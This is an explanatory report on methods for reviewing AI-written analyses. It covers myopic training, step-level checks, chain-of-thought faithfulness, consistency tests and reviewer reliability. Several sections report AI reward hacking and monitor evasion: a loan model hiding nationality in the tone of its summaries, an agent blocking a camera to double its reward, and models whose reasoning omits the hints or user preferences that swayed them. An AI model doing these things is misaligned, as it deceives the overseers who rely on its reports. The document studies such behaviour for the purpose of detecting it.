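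Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but encoded it in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. The monitor read everything the model wrote and almost never flagged a problem. Farquhar and colleagues revealed this by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications, which sharply reduced the model's score. The MONA model's score didn't change and was about as high as possible without using nationality.

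The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, an agent that looked somewhat further ahead could still do the job without cheating.

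The overseer's approval of a step must not depend on what happens after it. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it finished the task. The cheating returned, because the copy also responded to the tone of the summary. Registered Reports keep results out of the first review for a related reason.

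MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just prints the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The method can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems. They see it as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

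### Byrnes's objections

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, by Byrnes, examines a similar proposal by Holden Karnofsky. An AI writes down each step it proposes, people audit some of the steps, and training never uses the real-world consequences. Byrnes initially objected that reading the proposals doesn't control the thinking that produced them, and wanted a way to ensure that the AI has no plan other than the written one, rather than just hoping so.

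After an exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes accepted that the proposal solves one real problem, because it stops training from rewarding an AI for gaining power in the world. Byrnes still thinks it leaves a larger problem unsolved. An AI might acquire a goal that leads to good audit scores during training but to different behavior in a new situation. For example, it has to form expectations about the future to predict what auditors will like, and it may come to care about the future for its own sake. Karnofsky is more hopeful that solving the narrower problem is substantial progress. Farquhar and colleagues also make a limited claim, that MONA removes one incentive to cheat, and they say a model could still cheat for other reasons.

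A side remark by Byrnes is more pressing for reviewers of written analyses. Training an AI on audit scores teaches it to make its proposals look good to auditors. Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check. Karnofsky replies that this habit wouldn't lead to an AI catastrophe, and Byrnes agrees, but it could still ruin a review process.

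Byrnes also objects that auditors lack context. An AI designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. The question could be vital or pointless, and an auditor can't tell which without knowing the design almost as well as the AI does. Since the AI's proposals are optimized only to pass the audit, the auditor must pick the useful one out of thousands that look similar. Byrnes concludes that the project would fail unless the audits repeated much of its work.

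Farquhar and colleagues' later paper offers a partial answer. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, so an overseer can approve steps they could not have thought of. For harder cases, the overseer could commission a research team or set up a prediction market. But this help has its own risks. In the loan test, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

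Rejecting reasoning that nobody can follow seems to lose less in reviewing reports than in training agents. Move 37 turned out to be a good move within one game, but a ten-year policy forecast can't be confirmed until long after the decision has been made. Because of the bolt problem, a reviewer still needs the background to each step as well as the step itself.

### Steps with no agreed answer

*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a model works from retrieved documents, a checker must assess both whether each step follows and whether the documents support it. Developers have begun to apply these models to other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols, and *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024)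 checks AI-written medical notes, using definitions of steps and errors developed with guidance from medical experts.

The medical checker also scores completeness separately. In one of its examples, a treatment plan leaves out an MRI scan. Every step in the plan could be correct, so a checker that assessed only the written steps would miss the omission.

Other kinds of work have no clear standard for judging a single step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the value of an agent's action often has to be estimated from the eventual outcome, which an early reviewer doesn't yet know. A process reward model is also a trained model that makes errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to maximize its scores can learn to exploit those errors without reasoning any better.

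A method for checking mathematical proofs can help with steps that nobody can settle. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has an AI checker mark each step *verified*, *flawed* or *open*. The checker may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error, and it leaves a step open if it can neither confirm it nor find such an error. It may not fix a step by supplying a better argument. The table applies these verdicts to an invented version of the ferry forecast.

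| Step in the forecast | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of similar lines survive without a subsidy. | Recount from the ferry register. | Verified |
| The subsidy covers a fifth of running costs. | Compare its terms with the operators' accounts. | Verified |
| This raises each line's chance of survival to 81%. | Look for evidence from earlier subsidies. | Open |
| The lines succeed or fail independently. | Look for risks they share. | Flawed: they all depend on the price of fuel |
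| At 81% each, the chance that at least 40 of 50 survive is 65%. | Repeat the calculation. | Verified, if the lines are independent |

Three of the five steps pass, but the unresolved one matters most. If the subsidy raised survival to 76% instead of 81%, the 65% chance would fall to 32%. The reviewer can't tell which figure is right, but can ask the AI system for its evidence and tell the decision-maker that the forecast depends on an unconfirmed judgment.

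Checking step by step also affects the reviewer. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes people using a tool that split an AI's data analysis into small steps. They felt more confident in their checking, and some said the tool made them think about unusual cases. But one felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, and several complained that they couldn't see what was coming next. A reviewer should read the whole argument before judging any part, and return to the conclusion after the last step has passed.

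## Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

An AI system can write a sound argument for a conclusion that it reached some other way. Step-by-step checks would rightly pass the argument, because they test only whether it is sound, not whether it produced the answer. Written reasoning is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what led the model to its answer.

### Discovery and justification

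Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the *context of discovery*, how someone came by an idea, from the *context of justification*, the case for believing it. Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, many later philosophers left discovery to psychologists because they thought a flash of intuition follows no rules, so only the later defense of an idea can be good or bad reasoning.

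*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks, whose workings people mostly can't interpret. In one case, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then found which three geometric properties most affected its predictions, formed a conjecture about them, refined it and proved it. Mathematicians can check the proof without understanding the network. Duede sees a problem only when the network's output is itself the finding, as in a medical diagnosis.

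A reviewer can judge an AI-generated analysis by its written argument alone whenever they can check that argument without trusting the system, as with a proof or a calculation they can rerun. If the lines are independent, the 8% baseline in the ferry example is correct whether the model calculated, remembered or guessed it.

Where an answer came from matters more when the reviewer has to rely on the system's judgment. The unconfirmed step in the ferry forecast is the 81% chance of survival with the subsidy. That figure deserves some weight if it came from the record of earlier subsidies, and very little if it came from an email in which the client hoped for good news.

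How a model reached its conclusion also matters when evidence may be missing, because the model can ignore a contrary study without making an error in any step. A reviewer who approves one report often wants to know whether to trust the next, and the stated reasons help the reviewer judge that only if they determine the system's answers.

The idea that it doesn't matter how a conclusion was reached is fairly recent. Bacon and Newton thought that using the right method helped to establish the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the opposite view spread in the 19th century, as judging theories by testing their consequences became more common. Nobody can yet test the consequences of a ten-year forecast, so a reviewer has some reason to count the method behind it as evidence for or against it.

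### Two ways to test faithfulness

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, while the text describes something other than that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, as the loan model in the MONA experiments did by encoding nationality in the tone of a summary.

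In one common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They can't be certain that the hint caused any one switch because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input.

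In another test, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, then see whether the answer changes. This shows whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning leaves out something important. A hint test can reveal an omission, but only of the hint that the researchers planted.

### The first results

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention the cues.

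Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited a model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied these and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%. Its answer to this problem therefore depended on the written steps.

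In tests on eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without written reasoning, so it had little need for it. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest one did.

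Lanham and colleagues found no sign that these older models hid information in the wording of their reasoning, since rewording it left accuracy about the same. They also caution that reasoning written after the answer is chosen can still be faithful. For example, a chess player may see a move at once and then correctly name the threat that prompted it.

### Newer models

Reinforcement learning trained later models to reason at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more faithful. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hints. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

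Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained without permission 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54%, and their own supposed earlier answer 36%.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests the scores differ because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in between. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and one model's rate from 68% to 99%. Comparing two systems' faithfulness scores makes little sense unless both come from the same test.

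Young also searched the models' private reasoning and final answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The keyword search was crude, but the gap is large enough that a reviewer should ask for the reasoning itself rather than rely on the explanation in the finished report.

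An AI analyst is more likely to encounter a client's wishes than a professor's tip. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a software tool, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. The study then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

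All 15 models recorded their decision to follow the user's preference less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Answers that matched the preference with no recorded decision were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with a tool. Some of these answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence. Still, an agent that reads a client's files gets its evidence through a tool and has to infer the client's preference, and the models disclosed least under those conditions.

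Telling the models to explain how each source shaped their answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the disclosure gap between tool and message for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because disclosure of preferences in the user's message got worse.

Gema and colleagues also used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers from eight of the models. It rated an answer that followed the user's preference as more tailored than one that didn't about 72% of the time. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised that figure by at most two percentage points.

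### Do explanations predict behavior?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that hint tests are losing their value because hints now seldom change the best models' answers. They propose testing whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it gives the model's real reasons.

They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other AI models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

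(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were informative but left most of the errors in place. Scores were highest on diabetes cases, at 43% on average, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%. This is a bad sign for policy assessments, which often depend on values.

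A model's own explanation was only slightly more useful than one by a different model that had given the same answer (the scores for the GPT-5 family were 36% and 32%). Mayne and colleagues take the consistent difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who read only the first answer would see a coherent principle and have no reason to suspect that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

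The newest models may be harder to judge by their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. It can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, which resembles Lanham and colleagues' finding about easy questions. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so a reviewer usually can't look up how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make that reasoning weaker evidence, because the model can learn to write acceptable reasons without changing what drives its answers.

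### Correct answers with faulty steps

When a correct answer follows flawed reasoning, the model may have reached the answer some other way. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, looked for such cases in 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models. The questions covered arithmetic, general science and facts that the models had to combine from several sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning.

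Three AI judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani counted the reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this rule, a single wrong step makes four-step reasoning count as flawed but not ten-step reasoning, even if the error ruins the argument. In one example of the problem, a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but both steps are wrong, because 15% is 0.15 and 80 times 0.2 is 16.

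*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied models that answered questions from supplied documents. It counted a reasoning step as unfaithful if the documents didn't support it and it didn't follow logically from them. A step can be unfaithful to the documents in this sense and still accurately show how the model reached its answer, for example if the model relied on a fact it made up.

People labeled 2,044 steps in 437 pieces of reasoning. Of the pieces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. When models had to combine facts from several documents, the most common fault was a claim that none of the documents supported. In logic questions, misreading the argument and drawing a stronger conclusion than the premises allowed tied as the most common faults.

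The two studies' percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as confirming each other. Suppose 100 of 200 solutions contain a faulty step, and 50 of those reach the right answer, as do 90 of the 100 clean ones. Pham and colleagues' method gives the share of faulty solutions that reach the right answer, which is 50%. Advani's method gives the share of right answers that come from faulty solutions, which is 50 out of 140, or 36%.

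Neither figure is a good estimate for a current system's reports. Advani's models were small and are now old, and Pham and colleagues chose cases on which AI judges had disagreed. A faulty step also doesn't prove that the answer came from outside the written reasoning, since the step may have been unnecessary or two errors may have canceled out. The studies do establish that even when a reviewer has a correct answer, it is weak evidence for the reasoning above it.

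### What a reviewer can infer

An admission in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence of its real motive, since a model has little to gain by inventing a bad one. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had good reason to believe Claude Fable 5 when it described its reruns as fishing for better results.

Silence is much weaker. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a client's email swayed a forecast, and finds no mention of it in the reasoning. If the model would admit such an influence 70% of the time, about the average in Young's test, the chance falls to 7%. If it would admit it only 25% of the time, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's test, the chance falls only to 16%. (Both figures assume that the model never reports an influence that wasn't there.)

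A better check is to run the analysis again without the email, and again with an email expressing hope for the opposite result. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance. If the average forecast moves from 65% to 50%, the email influenced it, whatever the reasoning contains. If the average stays the same, the reviewer can set aside the worry about the email, though something else in the client's files may have affected the forecast.

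The reasoning can also help a reviewer decide what to check. It may reveal an assumption that the final report leaves out, or a source that the model read and then dropped. The reviewer still has to compare the facts with their sources and rerun the calculations. Someone should also search for missing evidence before reading the model's argument, because reading it first would influence where they look.

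## Tests that need no outcome

A reviewer can rerun an analysis without the client's email before anyone knows the outcome, because the test only compares the system's answers with one another. Other tests that compare answers this way can also expose a bad analysis on the day it arrives.

### Consistency checks

Suppose a reviewer asks the system behind the ferry forecast three more questions, each in a new session. The system gives a 40% chance that fuel prices will jump, a 30% chance that at least 40 lines survive if prices jump, and a 70% chance if they don't. Those answers imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%, but the report gives 65%. The four numbers can't all be right, and the reviewer can see this without knowing anything about ferries.

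Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into an automatic test. They put logically related questions to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one at a time, and measured how inconsistent the answers were. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the researchers could also calculate Brier scores. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score, for questions from forecasting platforms and questions written from news articles. A value near 1 means the more consistent models were also more accurate.

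| Rule | What the stated probabilities must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than either one, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
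| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either one, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q without P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × (Q if P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P × (Q if P) × (R if P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P = (P if Q) × Q + (P if not Q) × (1 − Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two conditional rules were the best guides to accuracy, and several others were almost useless. The fuel-price check on the ferry forecast uses the expected-evidence rule, one of the weak ones. The check still proves that something is wrong with that forecast, but passing it gives little reason to trust a system.

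Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. Over all ten rules together, inconsistency had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Errors on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, which is not far behind. (A second measure of inconsistency did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

### Inconsistency as a betting profit

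Paleka and colleagues measured violations of ten different rules in the same unit, the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A bettor could then sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, for a profit of 20 cents whoever wins.

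Their version uses a market in which each bet moves the price. A bettor who moves an event's probability from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The violation is the largest profit the bettor can be sure of. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, this works out as

violation = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

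For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the violation is about 0.01. For 0.6 and 0.6, each root is 0.490, the sum is 0.980 and the violation is about 0.04. The bets give the same result for the second pair. The bettor moves both probabilities from 60% to 50%, loses 0.18 on whichever event happens and gains 0.22 on the other, for a net gain of about 0.04.

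Doubling the excess from 10 points to 20 therefore quadruples the violation. Tiny mismatches produce almost no violation (0.5 and 0.51 give 0.0001), which is useful because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The same 10-point gap produces a larger violation near certainty, so 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057.

Paleka and colleagues counted any violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on platform questions.

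They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, worked out the bettor's best prices and used those as the new forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program had corrected, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

### Newer models

Models released since 2024 still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 14 related questions about a stock's return the next day. In one bad case, a model gave 40% to a small fall and 38% to a small rise, which sum to 78%, but 82% to one or the other. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

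The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Brier scores covered a much narrower range, 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Differences in guaranteed profit were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for Brier scores. These results come from one kind of question, and some models' training data may have included the stock returns, which would distort their Brier scores.

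The test works equally well on distant events because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked one model about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar.

When the same model was given all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency nearly disappeared. Consistent probabilities within a single report are therefore weak evidence of a sound forecaster, and the reviewer should ask the related questions in separate sessions. This may also be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached the more favorable conclusion that most models already handle nested and mutually exclusive outcomes correctly.

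In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, released in November, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) repaired inconsistent forecasts in a way that did improve accuracy. They began with forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. They trained a small model to read the forecasts on a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them all. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, and inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model that reconciled the forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

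Their example shows why the reasoning matters. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. Moving both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. A reader can't tell which forecast to trust from the numbers alone, but might be able to from the evidence behind them.

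### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a similar case for questions with three possible answers, where a system can assign 1/3 to each answer and 2/3 to its negation, satisfying every rule in the test while providing no information. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a dogmatist does as well; for example, someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

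The ferry forecast could fail in the same way. If the system has misread the subsidy as covering half of running costs, all its answers may be consistent with that mistake. A consistency check would then miss the error, because it only detects when a system has no single view of the subject. If developers start training models to pass these checks, passing will become weaker evidence, as Paleka and colleagues warn.

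### Changing one detail

A *sensitivity test* changes one thing in the request and compares the answers. If the change is irrelevant, the answer should stay the same. Andrews and Sarkar added stray remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," to their stock questions. Most of the remarks made the model's forecasts significantly less consistent, and the worst raised inconsistency about tenfold.

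Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, check whether a model's forecasts of past events draw on hindsight by changing the date in the request. In their example, a model is given the US growth, inflation and interest rates of May 2005, told to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. They then repeat the request with the same figures but a date well after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would give the same spread of forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. Failing this test is a good reason to distrust a backtest, though passing it would not have proved the absence of hindsight.

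Changing an important input should change the answer. If a reviewer sets the ferry subsidy to zero, the 65% forecast should drop to about 8%, the chance without a subsidy. If it falls only to 50%, the system's case for the subsidy didn't produce the number. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) gave models relevant news on 1,613 occasions and compared their shifts with those of human forecasters. The models often moved in the right direction but much too little. They were small models, so newer systems may well do better.

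A reviewer can also test an analysis by removing evidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a test that removes one news article at a time from 354 forecasting questions and checks whether the forecast and the reasoning change together. The test also reruns each original request unchanged to measure how much answers vary by chance. It can miss an important fact that two articles both report, because removing either article leaves the fact available in the other.

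Sensitivity tests are good at finding answers that depend on the wrong things, but they don't catch a false claim that the system repeats under every wording of the question.

### Giving the data to someone else

A second analyst can work from the same data without seeing the first result. Bertran and colleagues describe a project in which 29 research teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

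AI makes this practical as a routine check. One question Bertran and colleagues studied was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Even among analyses that passed an audit, some estimates were positive and others negative. The differences came from choices such as which survey years to combine. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even an identical request can lead to different conclusions, and recommends running it many times.

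Disagreement is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show who is right. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports on AI analysts that reexamined published papers. Their alternative choices affected 55 findings, and for 41 of these only one analyst had caught the problem, which is a good argument for using several. A medical expert then studied some of the cases that looked most serious, including five from one AI analyst. Two of the five would have changed the paper's conclusion, but in both the original choice was probably more defensible than the alternative. The other three only qualified the conclusions.

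Agreement can mislead too, because analysts who share a source of error will agree on the wrong answer. For example, ten analysts working from a register that still lists closed ferry lines would all overestimate how many lines survive. Suppose three analysts are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases. But if most of their errors come from a flaw in shared data that makes all three wrong 15% of the time, they are all wrong in about 15% of cases.

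AI analysts can also draw on the same memorized text. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* acknowledges that its models had probably been trained on most of the papers they reanalyzed, and on some of the published criticism. The researchers had no test to distinguish recall from fresh analysis. Using different models only partly addresses this problem, since they are often trained on the same text.

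### Predicting what skilled forecasters will say

When a question has no known outcome, a forecast can be scored against other people's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and rewarding each forecaster for predicting the other team's median answer. If the other team answers honestly, a forecaster's best prediction of that median is usually their own best guess at the truth.

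They tested this incentive on 1,284 people, who forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where lower is better.

| Reward | Median error |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
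| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable here, and both beat the third. On a measure that also covered the forecasters' stated ranges, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants were predicting known experts rather than their peers, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful. The result is good evidence for using a skilled panel as a stand-in for the outcome, but weaker evidence for having peers score one another.

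The method can reward laziness. If three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree, they could all do serious research and answer 500 million, or all write 0 without doing any. Karger and colleagues argue that including one forecaster known to work hard can prevent this, because the others then have to match a researched answer. Friends on opposite teams could still collude. Copies of one AI model make a poor panel because they would probably agree without colluding or doing any research.

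Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range questions. It can identify a forecast that skilled people would find eccentric, but it penalizes anyone who is right when the panel is wrong. A forecaster who had given AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, when the leading forecasters said 5%, would have scored badly under this method.

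### Worlds that researchers can replay

Forecasts about a computer game can be checked against real outcomes without a long wait. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events up to turn 270, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities. The software then continues the game and scores the forecasts.

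Lee and colleagues can also score causal forecasts because they can copy a saved game. They change one thing in the copy, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and play it to the end. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was an actual switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues describe these causal tests as demonstrations, so the result is an early sign of difficulty, not a measure of its size.

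Games can also reveal an error that every forecaster shares, because the outcome doesn't depend on their opinions. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of forecasts of how much gold a civilization would have. At the longest horizons, about half of the results fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast, instead of the expected 10%.

Skill at Freeciv is only a rough guide to skill elsewhere. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Freeciv scores and scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions was 0.43. The game has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't adapt as people would. Alexander suggests the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may still be similar in both settings, but nobody has confirmed this. A reviewer could use game results to choose between AI systems, but not to decide whether 81% is the right figure for the ferries.

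## Who reviews, and how often they are wrong

In every check described so far, a person or an AI model has to decide whether a missing run log, an unsupported step or a pair of inconsistent probabilities is serious enough to invalidate the analysis. We can test how reliable these reviewers are. One test has a reviewer assess the same paper twice to see whether the judgments match. Another gives the reviewer a paper with planted errors to see whether they are caught.

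### How often reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021), according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026).

That is only a little better than a lottery. Suppose each committee accepts 100 of 400 papers, and 50 of those are the same. They also agree on 250 rejections, so they agree on 75% of the papers. If both had picked their 100 papers at random, they would share about 25 acceptances and 225 rejections, and agree on 62.5%. The committees' agreement is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call that fraction Cohen's kappa.

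Two reviewers can both be right about the faults they found and still reach opposite verdicts. When Kim and colleagues compared human reviews of the same paper, only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's. For someone deciding whether to rely on an analysis, a list of specific faults is therefore more useful than a score, because anyone can check whether a fault is there.

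### What reviewers miss

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes three trials in which researchers planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to human reviewers. In one, 221 reviewers at a general medical journal found an average of two of eight weaknesses, and 16% of them found none. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training packages helped only modestly.

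At a 30% detection rate, a single reviewer misses a serious error 70% of the time. Three reviewers working independently all miss it 34% of the time, provided the error is no harder to find than most.

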